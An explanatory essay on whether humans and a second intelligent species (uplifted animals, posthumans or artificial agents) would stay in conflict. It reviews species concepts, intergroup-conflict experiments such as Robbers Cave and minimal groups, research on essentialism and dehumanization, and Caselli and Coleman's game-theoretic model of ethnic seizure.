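# Humans and a second intelligent species: does difference in kind make conflict persist?

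## What would count as a second intelligent species, and what would "difference in kind" mean?

In philosophy, futurism and science fiction, a second intelligent species is a population of beings, other than present-day humans, who share a world with humans and can reason, plan and make agreements at roughly the human level or above. Some writers expect that such a population and humanity would be lasting rivals because they were different kinds of being. Others doubt that the difference alone would cause much conflict, and expect conflict to come from the things humans already fight over. The disagreement is hard to settle as usually stated, because "species" and "kind" each cover several things that need not occur together.

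### Three candidates

One candidate is the uplifted animal. *Uplift* means raising the intelligence of non-human animals by technology. The word in this sense seems to come from the novelist David Brin, whose *Sundiver* (1980) is the earliest source in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *uplift* entry. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Uplift* entry, stories of failed or blasphemous uplift go back to H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), and later authors had their altered animals wage war on humanity, serve it as slaves, or leave to live by themselves. In *Excerpt*, an introduction to a new edition of his novel *Startide Rising*, Brin complains that earlier writers always assumed humans would abuse the power. His own dolphins and apes have many of the rights of citizens, and their sages sit on human councils. The fiction became a proposal in the mid-2000s, when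 George Dvorsky argued in *All Together Now* that humans have a duty to uplift animals such as the great apes and make them "equal social partners". *Animal Enhancement, Uplift or Augmentation?* (Gayozzo, 2021) distinguishes uplift from augmentation, which only helps animals to survive among humans. A device that helped a dog cope with city traffic would be augmentation, because it would not make the dog more intelligent.

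A *posthuman* is a human, or a descendant of humans, changed so much that it may no longer count as human. The idea became widely disputed around 2000, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep made genetically redesigning people seem near. The molecular biologist Lee Silver predicted in *Remaking Eden* (1997) that parents seeking genetic advantages for their children would eventually split humanity into two species or subspecies, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty against cloning and inheritable genetic changes, partly because they feared such a split could lead to genocide between the two groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that modified people would more likely form a continuum overlapping with everyone else.

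"Posthuman" has at least two meanings in this debate. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (for health, thought or emotion) far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, is concerned with a new biological species descended from ours, and uses "transhuman" for the stage in between. Under Bostrom's definition, a living person could become posthuman through treatment, and would still have human parents and perhaps human children.

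Artificial agents, computer systems that act on their own to pursue goals, are the remaining candidate and the only one that already exists in any form. Fiction has cast manufactured beings as rivals at least since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". The writers on uplift and posthumans mention machines mostly in passing. Brin hopes that new minds, including AI, will view their makers with tolerance. Bostrom thought in 2005 that superintelligent machines might raise fears of a takeover in perhaps a few decades.

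The level of intelligence such a being must have is only loosely defined. Gayozzo sets the threshold for uplift at intelligence comparable to a human's, enough to articulate language or use technologies. Some existing animals partly meet this standard. Dvorsky describes eight bonobos that the Great Ape Trust in Iowa settled in an 18-room house in 2005. They communicated through touch screens with over 250 symbols, and one of them could answer questions at the level of a three-year-old child. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that they would progress much further, because bonobos seemed unable to consider past or future or to grasp syntax. The ability to make promises and remember who broke them probably matters most for the study of conflict, because an animal without it can compete with humans for land or food but cannot be party to a treaty.

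### Why "species" fits these cases badly

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The best known is Ernst Mayr's *biological species concept*, which defines a species as a group of populations that breed with each other, or could, and that are reproductively isolated from other such groups. This definition does not depend on appearance. According to *Harmonizing hybridization dissonance in conservation*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon noticed that a horse and a donkey look more alike than some breeds of dog do. But a horse and a donkey produce an infertile mule, while the dogs produce fertile puppies.

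Reproductive isolation also comes in degrees. Butlin and Stankowski (2020) defend Mayr's concept in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?* and give the example of two groups whose members mate with a probability of 0.2 and whose hybrids are 0.3 times as fit as the parents. Isolation is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, where 1 is complete isolation. Specialists disagree about what such a number should measure. In the survey of evolutionary biologists in *What is reproductive isolation?*, some understood isolation as how few or how unfit the hybrids are, and others as how little genetic material passes between the groups.

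Another account treats a species as a lineage. On this view, an organism is human because it descends from humans in the right way. Resembling humans is not enough, and a child born without rationality or sociability is still human. A few philosophers, including Michael Devitt, still defend the idea that each species has an inner essence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary theory gives this idea little support, because mutation and drift can remove any trait from some members of a species, and related species share many traits.

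These definitions give odd answers for the three candidates. Chimpanzees and humans are already separate species, and raising a chimpanzee's intelligence would not make them more separate. An uplifted chimpanzee that could still breed with ordinary ones would still belong to their species. A posthuman defined by ability may likewise still be a member of *Homo sapiens*. Posthumans would become a separate species in Mayr's sense once, as Rueda describes it, human-posthuman couples could no longer have viable offspring. That might happen long after the two populations had begun to live as separate peoples, or never. The definitions do not apply to machines, because a computer program does not reproduce as any organism does. Even within biology, no single concept seems to serve every branch, partly because organisms reproduce in such different ways, as Gao and Rieseberg (2020) observe in *While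 neither universally applicable nor practical operationally, the biological species concept continues*.

People's beliefs about a group may matter more for conflict than the group's actual biology. Nineteenth-century polygenists taught that the human races had separate origins and were distinct species. Defenders of slavery found this doctrine useful even though it was false. Psychologists use *essentialism* to mean the belief that members of a category share a hidden, inherited nature that explains their behaviour. People can hold this belief about a nation, a caste or a brand of robot. So a machine could count as a second species politically without being one biologically. People might also fail to notice a new biological species if its members looked and lived like their neighbours.

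### Four parts of difference in kind

A *difference in kind* is a difference between groups that members cannot remove by learning, conversion or marriage. An immigrant can learn the language, a convert can change religion, and the child of a mixed marriage can belong to both families. A dolphin could not become human in any of these ways. Writers who appeal to such a difference tend to mean four things at once: a marker everyone can see, a boundary nobody can cross, a gap in ability or power, and different needs and values.

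A visible marker lets a stranger see who belongs to which group. Height is a human example, and Bostrom points out that the tallest nine-tenths of a population could in principle kill or enslave the shortest tenth but do not. An uplifted dolphin would have an unmistakable marker, while an artificial agent that dealt with people only in writing might have none.

A boundary between two groups is uncrossable when no member of one can join the other and no child can belong to both. Such boundaries are hard to find among humans. Hereditary caste comes close, since under its strict rules people stay in the caste they were born into and marry within it. But people made those rules, and some evade them by *passing*, or winning acceptance in a group they were not born into. The reproductively isolated posthumans that Rueda describes would have a firmer boundary, at least where children are concerned.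 The posthumans in Bostrom's 2008 paper would not, because living humans could join them.

Dvorsky cites the European colonisation of the Americas as a human example of a gap in power, in which technology gave the invaders a considerable edge. His label for the native societies, "Stone Age", hardly suits the cities and states of Mexico and Peru, and imported disease did much of the damage. That gap was not innate, and native peoples soon adopted horses and guns. A gap between humans and posthumans could be harder to close, since posthumans are by definition those with an ability beyond human reach. But greater ability does not necessarily bring greater power. As Bostrom points out, peaceful societies already contain people of very unequal strength and talent, and a handful of brilliant individuals without land, allies or weapons may be quite weak.

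Groups can also differ in what they need and what they want. In June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy gave a speech, which Annas and colleagues quote, on what Americans and Soviets had in common: a small planet, the same air, hopes for their children, and death. The two countries had different political values, but their shared needs gave them a reason to talk. Much of Kennedy's list also applies to dolphins, which breathe air and raise calves, but less of it applies to some other beings. A posthuman who expected to stay healthy indefinitely might not see death as common ground, and a machine needs electricity rather than air.

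The table gives rough judgements on how the four combine. The entries for beings that do not yet exist are guesses based on how their proposers describe them.

| Groups | Visible marker | Uncrossable boundary | Gap in power | Different needs or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and short people | Yes | No, heights form a continuum | Slight | No |
| Americans and Soviets, 1963 | No | No, people could emigrate or convert | Modest | Values yes, needs no |
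| Humans and the uplifted dolphins of Brin | Yes | Yes | Reduced on purpose | Partly |
| Humans and posthumans made by treatment (Bostrom) | Not necessarily | No | Possibly large | Possibly |
| Humans and a posthuman species (Rueda) | Unknown | Yes, for having children | Possibly large | Possibly |
| Humans and artificial agents | Not in writing | Yes, at present | Depends on what they control | Needs yes, values depend on design |

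Only the uncrossable boundary is permanent by definition. Markers can fade through intermarriage, weaker groups can catch up, and people can change their values. These other differences count as difference in kind when something makes them last, as when a gap in intelligence is genetic and no schooling can close it. Evidence about one part of difference in kind also cannot replace evidence about another. A finding that people distrust faces unlike their own has little bearing on a machine with no face, and the history of unequal empires has little bearing on two equals who merely cannot intermarry.

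### Onset, escalation and persistence

*Conflict* here means rivalry in which each side's gain is the other's loss, whether or not it becomes violent. Its *onset* is its beginning. It *escalates* when it becomes more violent or draws in more people, and it *persists* when it continues or recurs after the first occasion has passed.

Suppose human fishing crews and uplifted dolphins come into conflict because both want the same shoal of herring. The conflict escalates if the crews arm their boats and the dolphins begin cutting nets. It persists if, ten years later, herring are plentiful again and the two sides still treat every meeting as a contest. Scarcity explains why the conflict began but not why it continues. The cause could now be a grudge, mutual fear, leaders who profit from the conflict, or perhaps the fact that one side is human and the other is not.

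People often mistake arguments about one stage of a conflict for arguments about another. Annas and colleagues fear that ordinary humans might attack posthumans first, to avoid being killed or enslaved by them. This describes how a war might start, but not whether the survivors' grandchildren would still be fighting. A test of whether difference in kind makes conflict persist would need to examine conflicts that have already begun and compare how long they last between groups that differ in kind and between other groups, rather than count how often such groups start fighting.

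### Integration and segregation

If difference in kind prolongs conflict, one response is to separate the parties and another is to bring them closer. *Integration* means living under common institutions, with common membership and regular contact. *Segregation* means keeping groups apart in territory, institutions or law, and segregation by a new political border is called *partition*. Both integration and segregation can be chosen or imposed.

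Colonial authorities in the Americas imposed a sort of integration when, as Dvorsky recounts, they forced native people into English schools and converted them to Christianity. Dvorsky's example of chosen integration is a group of nearly 80 Nukak, a nomadic people of the Colombian forest, who walked out of the jungle in May 2006 and asked to join the "White Family". The choice may have been less free than it sounds, since Colombia's armed conflict was driving Nukak bands off their land in those years. South Africa's apartheid governments imposed segregation by race. Chosen segregation among non-humans exists only in fiction, such as Robert C. O'Brien's *Mrs Frisby and the Rats of NIMH* (1971). According to the SF Encyclopedia's summary, its laboratory rats prefer independence to life as pets or curiosities.

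Two species can live in contact without being integrated. In Cordwainer Smith's stories, the "underpeople", slaves whom humans have made from animals, live among their masters every day but are not members of the society they serve. Even the friendlier visions of uplift differ on how integrated the species would be. Brin's dolphins are citizens of a civilisation they share with humans. Dvorsky also wants a common society, but at one point he imagines a dolphin delegate at the United Nations, which would suggest that the dolphins had a state of their own.

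## How does hostility between groups start, and what does belief in a different kind add?

To judge what a difference in kind adds to a conflict, we need to know how hostile people become without that difference. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with boys at a summer camp and with strangers dividing small sums of money. In both, psychologists made the groups as alike as they could.

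### Hostility between groups that are alike

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a three-week camp for 22 boys aged about eleven at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the researchers chose healthy boys from one city who had similar family backgrounds, religion and schooling, and who had never met. The staff divided the boys into two groups, which came to call themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart until each had its own leaders and customs. Then they brought the groups together for a tournament that only one group could win.

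Within days the Eagles had burned the Rattlers' flag and the Rattlers had raided the Eagles. Sherif and colleagues found that by the end of the tournament, about 93 per cent of the friends each group named were its own members. The rivalry also changed the boys' standing within their groups, so some had personal reasons to keep the fight going. The Eagles' first leader, Craig, walked away from a tug-of-war his side was losing, and Mason, who took winning very seriously, replaced him. A large Rattler called Brown had lost standing by bullying smaller boys, but won it back by frightening the Eagles in a raid.

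The hostility outlasted the tournament. When the staff had the groups eat or watch a film together, the boys insulted each other. Relations improved only after the staff arranged a series of problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a truck that would not start. When Sherif and colleagues then repeated their measurements, the share of Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles had risen from 6 to 36 per cent, and the share of Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers had risen from under 8 per cent to about a quarter. Unfavourable ratings of the Eagles by the Rattlers had fallen from 53 to 4.5 per cent. Mason still wanted the Eagles to do things by themselves, but fewer and fewer of them followed him. So the conflict persisted, though only for a few days, between boys who did not differ in kind.

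Later work has damaged the experiment's reputation. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) draws on the staff's notes and interviews with participants. Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey had picked athletic boys, expecting them to be more competitive. Staff inflated scores to increase the rivalry, supplied the matches for burning flags, and photographed raids. They also let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the group would fall apart if it lost. A similar camp in 1953 had failed, even though staff pulled down a tent hoping one group would blame the other. When a winning team at that camp congratulated its opponents, a counsellor called the boys "soft". The psychologist Nick Haslam, reviewing Perry's later book in Australian Book Review, writes that Sherif aborted the 1953 study and then suppressed it.

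Perry's evidence makes it hard to believe that competition alone reliably turns ordinary children against each other. It does less to weaken the narrower point that hostility does not require a difference in kind. Because the adults staged grievances, the camp may even be a better model of politics, where leaders do the same.

Sherif explained the results by what the groups wanted. The psychologist Donald Campbell named this explanation *realistic group conflict theory*, whose central hypothesis is that "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". According to the theory, groups become hostile when they compete for something only one can have, and friendlier when they need each other to get something both want. Conflict escalates because each contest leaves a loser who blames the winner. Members also grow more loyal to their own side, and start to see friendliness towards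 the other side as betrayal.

In the 1970s Henri Tajfel and his colleagues looked for the minimum conditions that would make people favour their own group. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes the procedure, which psychologists call the *minimal-group* experiment. The experimenters assigned people to two groups at random but told them that the division depended on a trivial test. Each person then filled in a booklet to divide money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each recipient's code number and group. Nobody could award themselves money, and the groups had no history and never met.

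Suppose a page of the booklet lets participants give 19 points to a member of their own group and 25 to a member of the other group, or 7 and 1 respectively. The second option gives their own side 12 fewer points but puts it ahead. Participants leaned towards options like the second. Fairness also influenced them, but a lead over the other group mattered more to them than their own group's total. In a version by Billig and Tajfel (1973), people still favoured their own group when the experimenters told them that the division was random.

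Critics suggested that participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and some of those did not act on it. They add that if merely mentioning groups makes people compete, their readiness to do so still needs explaining, because the mention could as easily have led them to share equally or cooperate.

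A more serious criticism comes from the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White (2001), who calls the effect minuscule in *Are Ethnic Groups Biological “Species” to the Human Brain?* and points out that small changes in how experimenters frame the task can make it disappear. When he ran allocation experiments with real ethnic groups and more realistic stakes, people sometimes favoured the other group. Giving a stranger slightly less money is also much milder than burning a flag. Although the minimal-group experiments are good evidence that a label alone can produce a bias, they are weak evidence that it can produce a feud.

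Tajfel and Turner built *social identity theory* on these results. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. This offers a different explanation of how conflicts escalate and why they might last. More herring should end a quarrel between human crews and uplifted dolphins if they are fighting only over herring, but it will not if they are also competing over which of them is superior, because two groups cannot both rank above each other.

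The two theories also differ on unequal groups. Realistic conflict theory implies that the poorest and weakest groups should be the most hostile, since they have the most to gain. But Tajfel and Turner cite many studies in which members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori, thought less of their own group than of the dominant one. In the 1960s and 1970s this pattern reversed quite suddenly, often while the groups were becoming less deprived. Tajfel and Turner infer that inequality leads to open conflict once the weaker group stops accepting that it is inferior. If humans created a second intelligent species to serve them, it might go through the same change.

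### Thinking of a people as a species

Neither theory requires either side to believe the other is a different kind of being, but people in ethnic conflicts often do believe this. Gil-White argues that humans evolved a tendency to think of ethnic groups as if they were species, and that this tendency is a form of essentialism.

Gil-White argues that people copy those around them, so neighbouring populations settle into different customs. People with different customs misread each other, which makes dealings between them harder. Parents therefore look for in-laws who share their customs, and people come to marry within the group. Because children learn the customs from their parents, the customs wrongly appear to be inherited by blood. The group now looks a lot like an animal species: members mate with each other, produce more of the same kind, share many traits that are not obvious, and show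 their membership by dress or scars. In his view, these cues activated a mental faculty that had evolved for thinking about animals. The mistake was useful because someone who had met one member of a neighbouring people could guess how the rest would behave.

Gil-White tested the idea among the Torguuds, a Mongol people in western Mongolia who live near Kazakhs. He chose the place because the two groups herd the same animals, do not differ in class and look much alike, which let him rule out race and rank as explanations. He asked participants to imagine that a couple from one group gave up a baby to a couple from the other. The child learns the adopters' language and customs, never meets anyone from its birth parents' group, and never hears of the adoption. He then asked which group the child belonged to.

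Hochman (2013) reports in *Do We Need a Device to Acquire Ethnic Concepts?* that 59 per cent of the respondents in 1997 and 76 per cent in 1998 assigned the child to its birth parents' people. The samples were small, at 59 and 41 Torguuds. Gil-White thinks the percentage rose because he randomised the order of the questions in 1998, after using an order meant to discourage answers based on descent in 1997.

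People might class a child by descent only as a rule about names, like taking a father's surname. So in 1998 Gil-White also asked 23 Torguuds who had classed a child by descent whether a Mongol child adopted by Kazakhs would behave exactly like a Kazakh. Seventeen said it would still behave somewhat like a Mongol. This is better evidence of essentialism, but he asked only people who already classed by descent, so it does not show how common the belief is among Torguuds in general.

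Gil-White then told 14 people the adoption story with two Torguud clans in place of the two peoples. All of them said the child would become exactly like the adopting clan. He concludes that people do not think of an ethnic group as simply a very large family. But the result also poses a problem for his theory, because membership of these clans comes by descent too, and he reports that members mostly marry within their clan. Those are the two main features that are supposed to make people think of a group as a species. He could answer that the clans have no rule against marrying out, or that their customs barely differ.

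Unlike the Torguuds, most Kazakhs said that a child who grew up as a Kazakh and a Muslim was a Kazakh. At one party a group of old men said so in unison, but some young men then objected that a girl raised this way would never be a real Kazakh, because she would be "different inside". Gil-White thinks that many people who deny essentialism hold it intuitively. His guide Tsoloo insisted that upbringing decides everything, yet believed that only someone born to the neighbouring Uryankhai people could cast their curses. But Gil-White admits that he had supplied the word "inside" in that conversation himself.

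Hochman, a philosopher, replies that children can learn to think this way from their surroundings, without an inborn device. Any child can see that cats have kittens and dogs have puppies. In most societies children also constantly hear that people come in races, even from well-meaning cartoons in which a black family plays with a white one. He also objects that Gil-White has no good explanation for the many respondents who were not essentialists. The anthropologist Ma Rong had suggested one for the Kazakhs, which was that the old men grew up under a communism that put class above ethnicity, and the young men under a newer nationalism.

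Research on children supports part of each view. The psychologist Susan Gelman, in *Childhood Essentialism*, reviews studies in which children of four or five expect a rabbit that grows up among monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas. Children seem to think this way about animals everywhere. Which human groups they think of in the same way varies a great deal:

- In the United States, children's essentialism about race increased with age in a rural community but stayed low in a nearby urban one. It increased in Massachusetts but not in Hawai'i.
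- In Northern Ireland, children of eight to ten had essentialist beliefs about Catholics and Protestants, but mainly if they attended religiously segregated schools.
- Among the Vezo of Madagascar, children believed that being Vezo rather than Karany was inborn, although the adults around them held that work and religion decided it.

The Vezo children count against Hochman's view, since they had apparently not learned the belief from adults. The other cases count against the view that evolution fixed ethnicity or race as the target of this belief. Most likely, children readily believe in hidden natures, and their society largely determines which groups they apply the belief to.

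### Noticing race and noticing alliances

Another evolutionary account holds that race matters only as a clue to who is on whose side. In *Can Race Be Erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) start from earlier findings that people register the race of everyone they meet, apparently automatically. They doubt that humans could have evolved to do this, because our ancestors rarely travelled far enough to meet people who looked very different. But keeping track of alliances would always have been useful.

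To test this, they showed participants photographs of men from two racially mixed teams, with a remark from each man in an argument between the teams. They then gave participants a surprise test of who had said what. The mistakes showed how participants had sorted the speakers, because someone who sorts by race will confuse one black speaker with another more often than with a white speaker, and someone who sorts by team will more often confuse teammates. When race did not predict team, less than four minutes' exposure to the teams was enough to make participants sort by race much less. Earlier experimenters had weakened racial stereotypes, but none had weakened the sorting itself.

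Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, extended the result to alliances without team colours, which participants could infer from how people behaved. Sorting by race again fell, sometimes to nothing. Peaceful cooperation, with no common enemy, had the same effect. The same cues did not change sorting by sex, so participants had not become worse at noticing categories in general.

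These experiments measure what people notice during a short task, not how long the change lasts outside the laboratory, where race may still predict who lives near whom and who votes with whom. They also don't directly contradict Gil-White, because a Torguud might forget which speakers in a quarrel about pasture were Kazakh and still believe that a Kazakh baby stays a Kazakh for life. But they suggest that people can live with a visible difference without using it to tell friend from enemy.

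### Cause or excuse?

Adults who hold essentialist beliefs about a group are more likely to stereotype it and be prejudiced against it, according to Gelman. This correlation does not establish which comes first. Hochman suspects that dislike often comes first, and that people adopt the idea of a bad inner nature to justify treating others badly. The psychologist Gil Diesendruck has argued similarly that the wish to belong or to dominate produces bias, which then produces essentialism.

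Some of the evidence in Gelman's review fits this. In India, high-caste Brahmins held more essentialist views of caste than Dalits did, and in Chile only kindergarteners from better-off families consistently said that poverty was inherited and unchanging. Such beliefs are most convenient for these groups. But in the United States, several studies have found that young Black children hold more essentialist views of race than young White children do, which self-interest does not easily explain.

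Belief that the other group is different by nature could make a conflict last, even if the belief began as an excuse. At Robbers Cave, some of the boys were glad to rate the other group again because they had changed their minds about it. They might not have changed their minds if they had thought that Rattlers were born cheats. Gil-White gives the example of the Jews of Weimar Germany, many of whom spoke and dressed like other Germans and thought of themselves as German. The Nazis persecuted people with as little as one-eighth Jewish ancestry, whatever their customs or loyalties. An enemy who believes in an inherited nature will not accept good conduct or conversion as a reason to stop, and will pass the quarrel on to the next generation.

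Dehumanization is a related belief, which the handbook chapter *Intergroup Conflict and Dehumanization* (2025) defines as crediting people with fewer of the attributes that distinguish humans from animals or from inanimate agents. The chapter reviews evidence that dehumanization can prime, facilitate and justify harm, though all of this is disputed. If dehumanization only justifies harm afterwards, it cannot have started the conflict.

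There is evidence that dehumanization can come before violence and that it can come after. In *Dehumanization and Mass Violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) analysed the language of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda portrayed Jews as less and less capable of human mental experience, as one would expect if dehumanization prepared the way for killing. After the killing began, it portrayed them as more capable of planning and intention, which fits the image of a dangerous conspirator better than that of an animal. In *Not Quite Human*, Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) reminded people of mass killings that their own group had committed, and these people then attributed fewer distinctively human emotions to the victims. Because the killings were long past, the belief could only have been a way of coping with them.

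Other psychologists doubt that dehumanization is as common as it seems. Harriet Over (2021), in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, points out that propagandists who call their victims vermin also call them criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. Earlier studies had found that people credit their own group with more human traits. Enock and colleagues (2021) found that this held for desirable traits, but that people were willing to attribute undesirable human traits to the other group. Much of what psychologists have measured as dehumanization may therefore be ordinary dislike.

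The effect on the people being dehumanized may do more to make conflict persist. Landry, Ihm and Schooler (2021), in *Hated but Still Human*, found that people became more hostile when they thought the other side saw them as less than human than when they thought it only disliked them. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau (2016) had found that people who feel dehumanized tend to dehumanize in return. If so, dehumanization by each side provokes it in the other, and this cycle could continue after both have forgotten the original dispute.

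### From imagined differences to real ones

Animals really do differ from humans in kind, unlike the human groups discussed so far, whose differences in kind are largely imaginary. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a questionnaire to measure *speciesism*, the practice of giving beings different moral worth because of their species. People's scores were stable over four weeks and predicted whether they would give money or time to help animals. Speciesism also correlated with racism, sexism and homophobia, which suggests that similar habits of mind may lie behind all of them.

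In the six studies reported in *Humans First* (Caviola et al., 2022), most of the 2,217 participants gave priority to humans even over animals described as having equal or greater mental capacities. Lower intelligence therefore does not fully explain why people rank animals below humans, although greater capacities did raise an animal's standing somewhat. Many participants also thought that members of any species should put their own first. These studies are the closest to direct evidence about uplift, and they suggest that a chimpanzee made as intelligent as a human would get more consideration than before, but still less than a human.

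The preference for humans over animals may be partly learned. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's.

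People can hold a group in low regard, however, without seeing it as a rival. Most people who eat pork feel no hostility towards pigs, because pigs cannot compete with them for land or status. Speciesism predicts that humans would treat a weaker second species badly. Lasting conflict would depend on whether that species could resist and whether it rejected a lower rank, as the subordinate groups Tajfel and Turner described eventually did.

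A real difference would, in one respect, make belief in a different kind harder to correct. The Torguuds who thought that a Mongol baby would grow up partly Mongol among Kazakhs were wrong, and experience could have corrected them. Someone who thought that an uplifted dolphin would grow up partly dolphin in a human family would be right about its body and diet, and perhaps about some of its temperament. People might then assume that other supposed traits, such as treachery, were inborn too. Children everywhere already think of animals as having inner natures, so nobody would have to teach them to see dolphins that way. Artificial agents, however, have no parents or offspring, so they lack the cues that Gil-White considers most important, and people may not think of them as a species in the same sense.

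The alliance experiments are more encouraging, although it is uncertain whether they apply to species. People sorted others by race less when race stopped predicting who cooperated with whom, but sorting by sex did not fade. Humans would probably keep noticing who was a dolphin, however well the two species got along, because the difference, like sex, would be large, physical and relevant to reproduction. But men and women also notice each other's sex, and they have never split into two groups at war. One reason is that they live in the same families and have children together, which humans and dolphins could not do.

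## Does a boundary that nobody can cross make conflict last?

A boundary could prolong a conflict if people believe that those on the other side have a different nature. Economists and political scientists have proposed another mechanism, which works even if nobody believes this or dislikes the other side. A group that seizes something valuable must then stop the losers from joining the group, which is easier when the losers cannot change the trait that identifies them.

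Fearon (1999) makes an informal version of the argument in *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together*. "Pork" means the jobs, contracts and funds that politicians hand out. Everyone wants more of it, and each share shrinks as more people qualify. If a winning party gave jobs to anyone who joined, everyone would join. An ethnic coalition avoids this problem because people judge someone's ethnicity by their parents. Fearon remarks that a person who learned fluent Armenian and adopted every Armenian custom would still not count as ethnically Armenian. Huber (2014), in *Ethnicity or class?*, applies similar reasoning to elections. Where a great many voters are poor, a party of the poor would be so large that each member would gain little from winning, and some would do better in a smaller ethnic party.

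### The game

In *On the theory of ethnic conflict*, Caselli and Coleman (2013) modeled the idea as a formal game between two groups. Group A is stronger and makes up a share n of the population, and group B makes up the rest. Each member of A has a private income yA, and each member of B has yB, from skills and other things that nobody can take away. The country also has a resource, such as land or minerals, worth z per head.

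The As move first and choose between peace and seizure. In peace, everybody gets an equal share of the resource. Seizure gives the As the whole resource but destroys a fraction δ of everyone's income, because repression is expensive and talented Bs can no longer do the best jobs.

Each B then decides whether to pass into group A. Passing costs a fraction φ of the B's private income, since a passer may have to move to a distant town, lose business contacts, bribe an official for new papers or give up a religion. Caselli and Coleman call φ the *ethnic distance* between the groups. It is zero if the groups are indistinguishable and infinite if nobody can pass. Bs who pass share the resource equally with the original As, who cannot tell them from other As.

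Let n′ be the share of the population in group A once the passing is over.

- An original A gets yA + z in peace and (1 − δ)(yA + z/n′) after a seizure. Seizure therefore pays only if n′ is below ñ = (1 − δ)z/(δyA + z).
- A B gains by passing as long as z/n′ is greater than φyB. Passing therefore stops when n′ reaches n̄ = z/(φyB), and never begins if n is already larger than that.

The As foresee this, so they seize the resource if and only if max(n, n̄) < ñ, meaning that group A would still be small enough for the seizure to be worthwhile after the infiltrators arrive.

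A simplified example leaves out private incomes and makes the cost of passing a fixed amount. Suppose 60 As and 40 Bs share 100 units, so each person gets 1 in peace. Seizure costs 10 units and leaves 90 to be shared equally by the As and any Bs who pass. If passing costs less than 1, Bs keep joining until each share falls below 1, so the As lose by seizing. If passing costs 1.2, Bs stop joining once 15 have passed, because 75 people then share the 90 units and get 1.2 each. The As are still better off than in peace. If passing costs 1.5 or more, no Bs join and each A gets 1.5.

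The 15 who pass gain nothing, because each uses up 1.2 units to pass and gets a share worth 1.2. In total, the As gain 12 units and the Bs lose 40. The other 28 are wasted, 10 on the seizure and 18 on passing.

### Distance, wealth and size

The prediction about distance is that seizure is more likely when passing is harder. The prediction about wealth is that seizure becomes more likely and then less likely as the resource grows, because a small resource is not worth seizing and a very large one attracts so many infiltrators that seizing it is pointless. The table shows this by changing the number of units in the example while keeping the cost of seizure at 10.

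| Units to share | Each A in peace | Each A after seizure, if passing costs 1.2 | Each A after seizure, if nobody can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 150 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.33 |

With a prize of 150 units, all 40 Bs would give up 1.2 each to join the As, and the As would have done better to leave things alone. If nobody can cross, the As' temptation never falls and keeps growing with the prize.

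The size of the stronger group matters because a group that includes nearly everyone has few people to take from. If there were 95 As in the example, they could get at most 90/95 each, which is less than 1. Caselli and Coleman also predict more seizure when the As are poor, because they have less to lose from the disruption, and when the Bs are rich, because they lose more by passing as As.

In a longer version of the game, the Bs can fight back. If they do, they keep part of the resource, though less than half, and the fighting destroys more than seizure alone would. A small group has the most to gain per head from taking everything, so a large group may attack first to prevent this, even if it would have preferred peace. In the 2006 version of *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, Caselli and Coleman find that these pre-emptive conflicts occur where passing is hard and the resource is relatively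 small. They suggest that this is why majorities that persecute a minority so often accuse it of plotting against them.

### The historical cases

Caselli and Coleman ask why the Anglo majority in the United States excluded Black Americans for so long, but stopped excluding Irish, Italian, Jewish and Polish immigrants within a generation or two. They answer that the immigrants' children could have learned the accent, changed their names and passed as members of the majority. Separate water fountains for Italian-Americans, they suggest, would have been hard to enforce. They also cite Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), who found that light-skinned Black workers earned about as much as comparable white workers, while darker-skinned workers earned clearly less.

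Slavery is an obvious alternative explanation. Caselli and Coleman reply that it is unclear why white Americans would single out the descendants of slaves after abolition, and that slavery alone does not explain the advantage of lighter skin. But freed slaves began with almost no property and Southern landowners still wanted cheap labour, so landowners had a motive to keep them subordinate even if they could easily have passed as white.

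South Africa under apartheid fits the model better. The white minority was small, powerful and easy to recognise, and the country was rich in minerals. Caselli and Coleman attribute the end of apartheid partly to sanctions and partly to a fall in mineral sales, from 25 per cent of national income in 1980 to 11 per cent in 1994.

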